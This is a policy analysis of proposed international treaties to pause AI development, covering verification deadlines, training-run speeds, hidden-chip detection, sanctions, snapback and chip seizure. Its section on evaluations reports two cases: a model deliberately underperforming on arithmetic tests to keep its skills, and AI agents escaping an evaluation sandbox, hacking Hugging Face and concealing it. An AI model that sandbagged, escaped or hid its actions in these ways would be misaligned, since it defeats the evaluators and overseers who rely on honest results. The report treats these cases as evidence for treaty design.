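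The US government can still act forcefully. Earlier in 2026 it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report that Stan cites. The order restricted who could use the models but did not stop anyone from training them.

The European Union comes closest to having the power the treaty needs. Its AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, evaluate a general-purpose model and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The act scheduled these powers to start in August 2026 and backs them with fines. But they apply to the European market, so a company could stop selling in Europe and continue training elsewhere.

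China's position is less clear. The essay in Time includes China among the countries with an institute, but Scholefield and colleagues wrote a few months later that it had no official one. They cited research that identified five Chinese institutions that together do similar work. In February 2025 several Chinese research bodies launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, partly to represent the country in talks abroad, but it is a coalition of existing organisations, not a regulator. The Chinese government has plenty of power over Chinese companies, but the treaty also needs a Chinese body whose findings other governments would believe.

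An international network of AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were nine countries and the EU, but not China. They compare testing methods and run joint exercises, but the network can't give them orders. In December 2025 it replaced "safety institutes" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

### What an evaluation can establish

Evaluations can show that a model has a particular dangerous skill more easily than they can show that it is safe. Small changes in how testers phrase a question can change the score considerably, and nobody can list every way a model might do harm. Scholefield and colleagues note that Britain's institute has said its evaluations can't certify a system as safe.

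The researcher Luca Righetti argues that a model's failure on hard biology questions is more informative than its success. A model that can't answer them probably can't help anyone build a biological weapon, but one that can may still be unable to help an amateur do it. Righetti recommends tests that would persuade a sceptical politician, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts get further with the model's help. Such a trial might be convincing enough to justify a pause, but it would probably take months.

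Righetti's view that low scores are reassuring depends on the model performing as well as it can. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a British testing organisation, reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately got arithmetic questions wrong after reading that high scores would lead its developers to remove its arithmetic skills. An institute that relied on low scores could clear a model that had deliberately performed below its ability.

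Loss of control is the hardest risk to test, because a realistic test could itself cause it. According to Rough, AI agents escaped their testing environment during one of OpenAI's internal evaluations in the summer of 2026, hacked the machine learning company Hugging Face and took steps to conceal it. The incident provided very good evidence about those agents, but only after the break-in. With a much more capable model, such evidence could come too late to be useful.

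### Pause now or pause when danger appears

The Observatory's main argument for waiting is political. Many people find an immediate global pause unacceptable because dangerous AI may be far off and today's systems do a lot of good. A conditional treaty preserves those benefits and narrow systems for work such as climate modelling, and it relies on existing testers. It is also easier for sceptics to accept, because a government that thinks AI will never escape control gives up very little by promising to stop if it turns out to be wrong.

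MIRI prefers to stop well before AI becomes dangerous, and its book treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, allows only supervised AI work "staying far from ASI". Under the conditional treaty, a model could pass the point of no return between two audits. The Observatory accepts in its own essay that another breakthrough like the transformer might bring human-level AI within a few months of training, which would leave little time for tests and even less for resolving a dispute between institutes.

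MIRI's Aaron Scher adds that researchers may need a long time to learn how to build AI safely. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, he criticised plans to race ahead first, because some would leave only a couple of months to solve the safety problems. A late pause is also harder to enforce than an early cap. If several companies stop just short of a dangerous model, any one of them could build it with a little more secret training, while a company breaking an early cap would need to do more.

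Supporters of the conditional treaty can reasonably reply that the institutes could leave a wide margin and call a halt at the first worrying signs. The Observatory also wants the treaty in place before any breakthrough, so that governments wouldn't have to negotiate during an emergency. MIRI's cap is also risky, since Scher and colleagues accept that advances in AI could make it less effective.

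PauseAI argues that no country or company will pause for long while its competitors continue. This applies equally to a pause today and a pause after a bad audit. The conditional treaty would also require the pause at the worst time, when the leading developer was closest to a very valuable model.

The gap between the two positions depends on who bears the burden of proof. If developers had to convince the institutes that a model was safe, no frontier model could pass with current methods, and the conditional treaty would amount to an immediate pause above its compute threshold. If the institutes had to prove danger, training would continue whenever test results were inconclusive, and MIRI's objection would be very hard to answer. A workable compromise would put the burden on developers but set the threshold above today's largest models, so that existing systems stayed legal and developers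 had to wait for better tests before training the next generation.

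## Deadlines compared with the speed of a training run

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty sets no deadline for a pause, but both MIRI drafts give an accused state deadlines of hours or days. A large data center could finish an illegal training run before some of those deadlines expire. Several of the most important steps, including the council's ruling, have no deadline.

### The clocks in each draft

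| Step | MIRI book treaty | MIRI coalition agreement | Miotti-Wasil treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accused state acknowledges a concern | 36 hours | 36 hours | No deadline |
| Accused state clarifies what happened | 5 days | 5 days | No deadline |
| Council seeks consensus before voting | 24 hours | No limit, and no vote without consensus | No council |
| State admits inspectors after the council calls an inspection | 24 hours | 24 hours | Inspection rules left to later talks |
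| Council rules on the violation | No deadline | No deadline | No council |
| State halts an illegal run it discovers | Duty to halt, no deadline | Duty to halt, no deadline | Must have a tested plan for stopping runs at the cap |
| State obeys the council's orders | No deadline | No deadline | No council |

PauseAI's proposals set no deadlines for any of these steps. The MIRI drafts adapted their reply deadline from the Chemical Weapons Convention, shortening it from ten days to five. On If Anyone Builds It, the drafters explain that they did so because digital developments spread so quickly, and they add that even five days may be too long. Ten days is tolerable for chemical weapons because a nerve-agent plant will still be there when the reply arrives and its residues can last for years, but a training run might be over by then.

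Even a prompt reply may not resolve the accusation, because neither MIRI draft specifies what counts as a clarification. An accused state could meet the deadline by simply denying the violation.

Under the book treaty, a state that suspects a hidden run can raise its concern with the accused, wait five days for an answer and then request an inspection. If the council takes 24 hours to vote and the accused takes another 24 to open the site, inspectors get in after seven days. The wording also allows the five days to start from the acknowledgement, which would make the total eight and a half days. The state can also request an inspection under Article X without raising its concern first, which would get inspectors in after two days.

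The faster route also gives a violator less time to move chips and delete files, but the slower one avoids an inspection if there is an innocent explanation. Both estimates assume that the council takes up the request immediately and that its 24-hour voting rule covers inspections, although the rule appears in a paragraph about technical changes. If the inspection lasted three days and the council needed one more day to vote, the council would rule on day six by the faster route and day eleven by the slower one.

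The coalition agreement sets the same deadlines for the accused but none for the council. The United States and China must both agree before an inspection can start, and either can delay it without openly refusing. For example, an American delegate who wanted to protect a secret American project could keep asking for better satellite images. Negotiators could prevent this by letting the inspection go ahead after 24 hours unless a member objects in writing with reasons.

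### How long a run takes

Assuming a developer gets half of an H100's 990 trillion operations per second in practice, one chip performs

990 × 10¹² × 0.5 × 86,400 ≈ 4.3 × 10¹⁹ operations a day.

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap in both MIRI drafts and the Miotti-Wasil treaty, therefore takes about 23,400 chip-days. A violator who wanted a model much more capable than ordinary ones would probably need more compute, so the table below also gives times for 10²⁶ FLOP.

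The figures for the real sites in the table come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of data centers from satellite images and public records. Its *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) puts Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, at about 81,000 H100-equivalents. The largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* puts OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at just over a million H100-equivalents.

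| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 days | 6.4 years |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 7.7 months |
| 81,000 (Huawei, Horinger) | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days |
| 1,019,000 (OpenAI, Abilene) | 33 minutes | 2.3 days |
| 1,100,000 (Colossus 2) | 31 minutes | 2.1 days |

The times for the biggest sites are too short. Training steps have to run one after another, so each extra chip helps less than the last, and a small model couldn't keep a million chips busy. Epoch AI also counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one site, whether or not a network connects them. But a developer who trained with 8-bit arithmetic could roughly halve all the times in the table. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic when they estimate that the largest unmonitored set of chips, 16 H100s, would need two years to reach the cap.

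A state has 36 hours to acknowledge a concern, and about 15,600 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. In the five days allowed for a clarification, 4,700 chips could complete the same run. A violator who started the run on the day of the complaint would need about 3,300 chips to finish before the seven-day route ended, or about 11,700 to finish before the two-day route ended.

For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the deadlines favour the United States. The site at Horinger would need about a month, so inspectors who arrived after a week would find the run less than a quarter complete. Colossus 2 might finish the same run before inspectors arrived, even by the faster route. China would therefore have more reason to want short deadlines and to act without waiting for them. The gap is also likely to change. The capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months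 since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and each doubling halves the time a given run would need there.

Sites this large would be on the treaty's register, with monitors present. To train an illegal model there, a government would have to deceive the monitors or throw them out and race to finish, which arms-control experts call a breakout. Scher and colleagues accept that leaving so many chips in existence makes a breakout quick. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues would keep the chips so that people can go on using existing models, but other states may then have only days to respond.

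### Finding the run in time

No deadline starts until somebody raises a concern. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper for the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that detection of hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the illegal project gets smaller. It reports that satellites can reliably find data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100-equivalents) but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI has located the buildings housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

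Suppose a state hides 1,000 chips and starts a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. The run takes 23 days, so inspectors using the two-day route would arrive before it ends if someone complains within the first three weeks. With 10,000 chips, someone would have to complain within about eight hours. With 100,000, even an immediate complaint would be too late.

But a hidden cluster is a violation even before anyone uses it for training, and building and equipping a large one takes months. Inspectors who learned of it during construction would have plenty of time under either route. For big sites, discovering the chips early would help far more than cutting the reply time from five days to two. Small sites are harder to find, but a dangerous training run would take longer there. The worst case is probably a site of several thousand chips, which satellites might miss and which might still finish a run within a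 week.

### Why a fixed deadline gets weaker

The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rivals who pause AI development while one of them considers secretly resuming. The leader keeps its lead only if

D + ℓ < T,

where D is the time it takes to detect the secret program, ℓ is the time it takes to respond, and T is the time the follower needs to catch up. In Gan's example the follower starts six months behind. It needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped, because it has less and less to copy as it gets closer.

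Both sides keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret program that starts later goes faster. After a year of pause, the follower would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years only 5.7, although its visible lag hasn't changed. A rule that violations must be found within a year would be good enough at the start. A year later, a violation found after ten months would still meet the deadline, but the follower would already have had time to catch up.

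Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which is close to the recent trend. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A treaty that slowed chip production would also slow the rate at which the time available to respond to a violation shrinks.

These periods are much longer than the MIRI deadlines, so a few days for a reply hardly matter in this model. The steps without deadlines could matter a great deal. With an instant response, both countries in Gan's example find the agreement worth keeping for 18.9 months. A one-month delay reduces that to 14.8 months, and a two-month delay to 10.9. In the model, the leader responds by resuming its own development, which a halt treaty is meant to prevent. A council that instead tried to stop the violator would still have to act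 before the follower caught up.

In the model, MIRI's goal also requires much more monitoring than ordinary deterrence does. In the example, a 32% chance of catching a secret program in time is enough to make cheating no better than complying, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take nearly eight times as much monitoring, which is more than either country in the example would pay for. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the exact figures mean little. With other payoffs, reliably stopping a determined cheater would still take more monitoring than deterring a rational one, and MIRI thinks a single successful violation could be fatal.

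AI could shorten the available time further by speeding up AI research. Gan's scenario assumes that, with the same compute, research goes ten times faster once AI surpasses human scientists than it did when AI first automated machine learning engineering. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in about four years. That hundredfold drop would take about two years if research went twice as fast, and five months if it went ten times as fast. After the drop, a training run that now occupies 10,000 chips for nearly eight months would take 56 hours on the same chips.

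The MIRI drafts ban such research, but verification relies largely on watching and interviewing human researchers. If AI agents did the research on chips that a state had declared for running existing models, there might be few humans to interview. Scher and colleagues, whose agreement concentrates on training, acknowledge that once AI can substantially automate its own development, a treaty would also have to control how people run models.

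### Once the weights exist

A trained model is a file of weights. A model with 100 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each is a 200-gigabyte file, which fits on a memory stick. An ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second could send it abroad in under half an hour. If the council ruled against a state a week after the state's training run finished, the council could still take the chips, but it couldn't know how many copies of the model existed.

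The responses listed in Article XI of the MIRI drafts don't mention model weights. The council could perhaps order their deletion as a "restriction on AI activities", but inspectors could only confirm that particular copies were gone. The violator could also still run the model after losing its large data center. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so three can hold a 200-gigabyte model, and both drafts let anyone keep up to 16 without monitoring. A violator with only 16 chips couldn't improve the model much, though, because adding 10²³ FLOP of further training would take about five months.

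A late ruling can still justify penalties, prevent a second run and reduce the number of people who can use the model at the same time. That may be enough for a single model just over the cap, which would probably be no more dangerous than many models people already use. If the model could help amateurs build a biological weapon, the number of copies would matter more than what happened to the data center. A ruling would achieve nothing if the model were an ASI that had escaped human control.

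Stopping a run partway leaves some of the danger in place. Developers save copies of the weights during training in case of a crash, and a violator could take the latest copy to another site and continue training. A model stopped at 95% of the cap would also be almost as capable as one that had reached it. An order to halt should therefore require the state to hand over or seal every saved copy, a requirement that neither draft specifies.

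### Practising an emergency stop

The Miotti-Wasil treaty instead addresses speed in Article IV, which requires each state to develop at least one emergency plan and test it at regular intervals. The state must show that it can quickly detect and halt dangerous AI development, for example by stopping a run before or immediately after it crosses the cap. Alternatively, the plan can aim to stop a dangerous model from spreading, for example by cutting off the online interface customers use to access it. Cutting off the interface works only while the developer has the sole copy of the model.

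"Before or immediately after" is a stricter standard than any deadline in the MIRI drafts. On 100,000 chips, a run that has used 95% of its allowance will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 17 minutes. To stop it in time, somebody must be counting operations as they happen and already have the authority to intervene. The physical shutdown is easy if the chips are in one monitored building, because the operator can cut the power to all of them from a single point, as Koopmanschap and Barten note. A drill would be more likely to expose legal and human problems, such as a regulator with no power to give the order or night staff who don't know whom to call.

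The treaty doesn't specify how often states must hold these tests, and it doesn't require them to invite observers or publish the results. A government could comply by having officials discuss the procedure around a table once every ten years. A better clause would require an annual test at a working data center, with foreign observers timing how long the chips took to stop after the alarm. The operator would lose perhaps an hour of computing.

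Emergency plans are useful when a company breaks the rules and its government wants to stop it, but not when the government itself is responsible. Even then, other states might learn something from its refusal to hold a test. The treaty also provides for a hotline between national leaders, which could help if one government detected a suspicious run in another's territory. The MIRI drafts require a state to halt an illegal run that it discovers, but not to practise doing so. Adding drills would be cheap and would make the lack of a deadline for halting a run less important.

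### Fast rulings and wrong rulings

MIRI sets deadlines in hours and days, hoping the process will be "fast enough for parties to wait for rulings" before they resort to cyberattacks or military strikes. It also admits that no treaty can prevent a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. A government that expects a ruling within a week has a good reason to wait. But neither draft sets a date for the ruling, so a government can't know whether it will wait a week or three months, and MIRI's hope depends on the wait being short.

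Forcing the council to rule quickly could also lead it to find violations that never happened. In August 1997 instruments detected a small seismic event near Russia's nuclear test site on Novaya Zemlya, and some American officials suspected a secret test. Further analysis placed the event under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the site. The CIA announced in November, eleven weeks after the event, that it had not been nuclear. A council with a one-week deadline might have mistaken the earthquake for a test and found Russia in violation.

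Even a good test can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose there are 1,000 declared data centers, one of which is secretly training an illegal model, and a quick check of network traffic wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. The check would flag about ten innocent sites along with the guilty one, so a flagged site would have roughly a one in eleven chance of being guilty. That is high enough to justify a closer look but far too low to justify sanctions.

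The solution is to stop the chips quickly and take longer to assign blame. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, a mistaken three-day stop would cost the owner of 1,000 chips about $144,000 and the owner of 100,000 about $14 million. The treaty could compensate them from its budget. The pause power in the MIRI drafts could provide the quick stop at declared sites if it came with a deadline of, say, one hour. It would also need to cover runs that look illegal, because it now applies only when monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour.

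With the chips off and the saved weights sealed, the council could examine the evidence for several weeks without giving the developer time to finish the run. A state that refused to stop within the hour would lose those weeks, and the council could rule that same day on the refusal, which is a simple fact. Nobody can order a stop at a hidden site until someone finds the chips, so other states would still have to decide whether to wait for inspectors while the run continued.

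## Sanctions and other penalties short of force

Once the Executive Council has confirmed a violation, it has to decide how to respond. Article XI of both MIRI drafts suggests the four responses in the table below. The list is open-ended, and the council can also reprimand the state.

### Orders and requests

| Response | Who would have to act | Does the wording bind them? |
|---|---|---|
| More monitoring or restrictions | The violator | Yes ("require") |
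| Surrender of AI hardware | The violator | Yes ("require") |
| Sanctions | Other members | No ("call for") |
| Protective Actions | Other members | No ("recommend") |

The council can therefore give orders to the violator but only make requests of everyone else. Neither draft specifies what happens if the violator disobeys, though the council would presumably move on to sanctions. Disobeying an Article XI order wouldn't by itself justify force, because it is not among the violations that permit Protective Actions under Article XII.

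No member has to impose the sanctions that the council calls for. The UN Charter also lets the Security Council "call upon" states to apply sanctions, but Article 25 obliges them to carry out its decisions. The closest equivalents in the draft on If Anyone Builds It are two sentences in Article I. One obliges parties to carry out measures "set forth in this Treaty", which hardly describes sanctions that the council designs years later. The other requires each party to "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures against ASI development, but it covers only development in non-parties, and a state can satisfy it by not impeding those measures. If the council called for a ban on selling chip-making machines to a violator, the Netherlands could keep selling them without breaking the treaty.

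Congress once proposed a firmer rule for nuclear weapons. In *22 U.S.C. § 2429a–2*, it urged the president to seek a standing Security Council resolution under which any state without nuclear weapons that materially violated its safeguards agreement with the IAEA "would be subjected to" international sanctions, although the Council would still choose their scope. The Council has never adopted such a resolution. An AI treaty could similarly require every member to impose a few minimum sanctions, listed in an annex, after a finding of violation. Fewer governments would join on those terms, since most dislike giving up control of their trade policy.

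### Steps before force

Article XII contains a second list, for states considering a Protective Action. Except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", they must first try something milder. The article's examples are limiting trade or imposing other economic sanctions, freezing assets, refusing visas, and asking the UN Security Council to act. None of these steps requires a finding by the Executive Council, so the United States could freeze a Chinese AI company's assets on the day it first suspected a violation.

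The order of the list has no legal force. A state could start with the Security Council or never go there. It could argue that a single visa ban was enough, because Article XII sets no minimum severity and no waiting period to see whether sanctions work. In a post on states outside the agreement, MIRI describes a gradual escalation from sanctions to cyber operations and then to the seizure or disabling of hardware. Scher and colleagues also expect enforcement to start with diplomacy and sanctions. Article XII itself, however, lists cyber sabotage, seizure and military strikes together as options, in no set sequence.

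The exception for time-sensitive situations could cover most of the important cases, because a large data center can reach the training cap within hours and a state could call almost any large run in progress time-sensitive. The non-military steps are more realistic for slower violations, such as a banned research program or a warehouse of hidden chips that nobody has switched on. Negotiators could narrow the exception by requiring the acting state to estimate how long the run had left and explain why sanctions could not have worked in that time. The state would include this in the public statement that Article XII already requires.

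An appeal to the Security Council is the only step that could oblige every country to act. The textbook *Nuclear Disarmament and Arms Control* similarly argues that states can often prevent nuclear proliferation only if the Council agrees on binding measures. But the United States and China can each veto such measures, so an appeal against either would be a formality.

### Matching the penalty to the violation

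Neither MIRI draft links the severity of a penalty to the seriousness of the violation. Once a violation is found, the same four options are available against a state that registered its chips a week late and a state that secretly trained a model at a hundred times the cap. The council would probably treat them differently, but it doesn't have to. Protective Actions must be necessary and proportionate under Article XII, and states must minimise harm to civilians where practical, but Article XI imposes no such conditions on sanctions.

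Article IX of the coalition agreement requires each state to punish researchers and organisations that do restricted research, with penalties "proportionate to the severity of the violation". This would give them more protection against excessive penalties than states would have.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which MIRI used as a model for Article XI, has a rough scale of penalties. If a state fails to fix a problem by the deadline, the members' annual conference may suspend its rights under the convention. If a violation could seriously damage the convention's purpose, the conference may recommend collective measures such as sanctions. Especially grave cases go to the UN. MIRI's commentary attributes the power to recommend sanctions to the convention's Executive Council, but it belongs to the conference, where every member has a vote. This arrangement would be useful to copy, because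 the countries that vote for sanctions also have to impose them.

The convention also restores a suspended state's rights once it does what is needed to comply. When the conference suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, by 87 votes to 15, it tied their return to specific steps, including a full declaration of Syria's remaining chemical weapons. The MIRI drafts specify when Protective Actions must end but not when sanctions must. A state that had surrendered its chips, admitted inspectors and shut down its project would still need each government that had imposed sanctions to choose to lift them, which weakens its reason to cooperate. A simple remedy would be to end the sanctions automatically once the agency had certified, say, six months of full compliance.

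A treaty can set out a scale of penalties that its members fail to use in time. In April 2017, a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, Syria, killed about 80 people. The United States fired cruise missiles at a Syrian air base within three days, but Syria didn't lose its voting rights under the Chemical Weapons Convention until four years after the attack. Stanley-Ryan's *Achieving Chemical Weapons Convention Compliance in the Aftermath of Khan Shaykhun* finds that the convention's compliance system could not respond adequately, partly because of the concessions drafters make to win wide acceptance. The Center for Global Security Research's *The International Legal Framework for Management of the Chemical Weapons Prohibition* (2026) calls enforcement inconsistent and points to recent chemical attacks in five countries. If penalties under an AI treaty were equally slow, governments would have a strong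 reason to use force without waiting for them.

### Penalties in the other drafts

Most of the other drafts contain no penalties for states. The Miotti-Wasil treaty leaves enforcement to an agency that its members would negotiate later. TAISC, as Scholefield and colleagues describe it, includes compute thresholds and a joint laboratory but no penalty for a government that ignores either. Their own Conditional AI Safety Treaty also has none. The 2024 and 2025 versions of the PauseAI proposal would make developers liable for crimes that people commit with their models, but state no consequence for a government that allows a forbidden training run. *A Narrow Path* proposes a tribunal, which could fit penalties to individual cases if states agreed beforehand to carry out its rulings.

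The plan for a coalition of middle powers is the main exception. Its members would agree in advance on red lines for AI research and a response to each. The responses would escalate from tighter export controls through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation, and all members would impose them together. A government could then know the penalty for each step before taking it, and couldn't easily retaliate against one member alone. The plan aims these penalties at countries that stay outside its verification system, but a treaty could use the same method against its own members.

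Governments have been just as cautious in the AI treaty they have signed. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which Britain, the EU and the United States signed in September 2024, sets no specific sanctions for a government that fails to comply, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*.

### Do penalties make treaties work?

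The broadest evidence comes from a 2022 paper by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*. They collected 224 studies of treaties' effects and pooled the results of the 82 higher-quality ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently worked, while those on security, human rights, the environment and other subjects mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed able to make the latter group more effective.

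This favours the MIRI drafts over the proposals without penalties, but not conclusively. Governments choose which treaties to join, and they may accept strong enforcement only where they already intend to comply. If so, enforcement clauses would appear more effective than they are. It is also hard to know which group an AI treaty belongs in, since its purpose is security but it would operate largely by controlling trade in chips.

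Research on sanctions themselves is more discouraging. The standard collection of cases, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Elliott and Barbara Oegg, covers 204 episodes, mostly from the twentieth century. They gave each episode two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the target did what the sanctioning countries wanted and one for how much the sanctions had contributed. They then multiplied the two scores and counted a product of 9 or more as a success.

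| Aim of the sanctions | Episodes | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 43 | 22 | 51% |
| Regime change | 80 | 25 | 31% |
| Stopping a military adventure | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Weakening a country's military | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| Other major policy change | 33 | 10 | 30% |
| All | 204 | 70 | 34% |

Abandoning a secret ASI project would be a major change for a government, rather than a modest one like registering some chips it had overlooked, so the success rate of sanctions meant to force it is probably nearer 30% than 50%.

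The political scientist Robert Pape thinks even these rates are far too high. In 1997 he re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He argued that force had settled 18 of the others, and he rejected the rest for other reasons, for example because the target had never given in. Elliott replied that Pape counted sanctions as successful only if they worked without any help from force, although governments often combine the two. Her objection has some weight for the MIRI drafts, which always back sanctions with the threat of Protective Actions. But it also means that the higher success rates are little evidence of how well sanctions work when nobody is prepared to back them with force.

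Counting only the sanctions that governments imposed can also make sanctions look less effective than they are, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that this happened with nuclear weapons. After American laws in the late 1970s made cutting off aid a likely response to a weapons program, countries that depended on the United States mostly stopped starting such programs. The countries that went ahead had little to lose, and sanctions on them predictably failed. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea, but on Miller's account, North Korea is a poor guide to how Brazil or South Korea would respond to the same threat.

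The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium distinguishes three purposes of enforcement, which are to deter violations, to punish them and to bring a violator back into compliance. Sanctions might well deter a country from starting an illegal AI project, but they are much less likely to stop one already under way. The Iran nuclear deal came in July 2015, more than eight years after the first UN sanctions in December 2006, while a large data center can finish a training run within weeks.

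Sanctions also harm people who have no say in AI policy. Millar and Tilahun (2026) question the common belief that economic pressure is more humane than force. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Global Health*, covering 152 countries from 1971 to 2021, associated unilateral sanctions with about 564,000 deaths a year. It found no significant effect for UN sanctions. The study can't fully separate the effects of sanctions from those of the crises that led to them. Still, the possible harm is large enough that an AI treaty should favour measures against chips, companies and officials over general embargoes.

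### Snapback

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way around the Security Council veto, known as snapback. The Council lifted its sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear program. But Resolution 2231 let any country in the deal complain to the Council of "significant non-performance", and the sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution, and no member could veto their return.

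France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the process for restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. They offered to postpone the sanctions for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed, with four votes in favour and nine against. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin a week later, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month.

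MIRI cites the earlier sanctions on Iran as a precedent, but neither of its drafts has a snapback clause. If the book treaty had one, penalties would begin on a fixed date unless eight council members voted to stop them. An accused state could no longer protect itself by persuading five allies to stay away, because the council couldn't stop the penalties without a quorum.

The change would be greater in the coalition agreement, where the United States and China can each block a call for sanctions. If penalties took effect unless both countries voted to stop them, neither could block penalties against itself, but either could impose them on the other or on anyone else just by making an accusation. A safer version would start the countdown to penalties only after the technical body had reported a violation, and that report would have to be exempt from the two vetoes.

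Snapback in Iran's case restored sanctions that the UN Security Council had already written, but an AI treaty would begin with none to restore. Its members would have to agree on a package of sanctions in advance or make violators lose some benefit of membership, such as access to shared computing. Snapback's 30-day wait is also too long for AI, since 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 23 days. A week would be more suitable, with the chips switched off in the meantime if inspectors could reach them.

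The clause would also need to define who can use it. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018 but still tried to trigger snapback in 2020. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members rejected the attempt, most of them on the grounds that a country that had left the deal had no right to use its procedures.

Automatic penalties can still fail. Russia and China declared the restored UN sanctions on Iran invalid in 2025 and refused to apply them. Iran's foreign minister said in October that an inspection agreement he had reached in September could no longer be the basis for cooperation with the IAEA. Losing inspectors would be especially dangerous under an AI treaty, which would rely on them to check what declared data centers are doing. The penalties should therefore leave a violator some benefit that it would lose only by expelling inspectors.

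### Sanctioning the United States or China

If the council of the book treaty found that China had trained an illegal model and called for sanctions, many members would hesitate to risk Chinese export restrictions over a model that had harmed nobody. China makes about 90% of the world's rare earth magnets, which go into cars, wind turbines and missiles. When it restricted exports of some rare earths and magnets in April 2025, in a dispute over American tariffs, several carmakers had to halt production within weeks.

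Cutting off advanced AI chips, the most obvious penalty, would also put limited new pressure on China, because the United States has restricted their sale there since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. China has responded by building up its own chip industry. Broader sanctions have a poor record against large economies. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, but Russia kept fighting in Ukraine, and China's economy is roughly nine times the size of Russia's.

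If the United States broke the treaty, other members would control more of what it needs. As MIRI's post explains, American companies design most AI chips, but TSMC makes almost all of them, mainly in Taiwan. TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and two of the three main suppliers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could together stop most new chips from reaching American data centers. They could not switch off the chips already there, which would be more than enough for an illegal run.

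They would also be taking a serious risk. Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, as does the Netherlands through NATO. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that dependence on American or Chinese AI exposes a country's economy and politics to decisions made elsewhere. A government whose hospitals and tax offices ran on American models would hesitate to vote for sanctions on the United States. The United States could also offer each member a separate deal in return for withdrawing its support. In 1935 the League of Nations left oil out of its sanctions on Italy, partly because its members feared that Italy would respond with war. It dropped the sanctions the next year, after Italy had conquered Ethiopia.

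Penalties on individuals may also be hard to agree on. Scher and colleagues raise the idea of making it a crime against humanity to deliberately seek to build ASI. Opinio Juris' *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025) points out that a compute cap would have to control companies and researchers as well as governments, and suggests learning from bodies such as the International Criminal Court. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor and several of its judges over investigations into American and Israeli conduct, and it could do the same to the staff of an AI agency.

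The coalition agreement already contains one modest penalty that neither the United States nor China can veto, because each country's inspectors can refuse the other's declared training runs. If China caught the United States cheating, it could refuse to approve any American run above 10²² FLOP until the United States had handed over the illegal model and opened the site. American companies could keep using their existing models but couldn't legally train new ones above that threshold, and no other country would have to give up any trade. A government determined to build ASI would ignore the refusals, but they might persuade a government that had broken the rules once and still wanted the agreement to survive to comply again.

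## Seizure, disabling and custody of AI chips

Seizing AI chips or switching them off directly limits what a violator can train, whereas sanctions put pressure on its government while its data centers keep running. Only the two MIRI drafts have rules for seizing or disabling chips, and those rules leave open where the chips would go and who would pay for them.

### Five ways to take chips out of use

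| Measure | What happens | Status in the MIRI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered surrender | The violator gives up hardware after a finding | Article XI |
| Transfer to custody | An agency or a third country holds the chips | No rule for violations |
| Supervised destruction | Inspectors watch the owner destroy the chips and certify it | Article V, as a rule for retiring chips |
| Remote disabling | Someone outside the facility switches the chips off | A possible monitoring method in the coalition agreement, otherwise only an idea in the notes |
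| Forcible seizure | Another state intercepts a shipment or takes chips from a site | Article XII, as a Protective Action |

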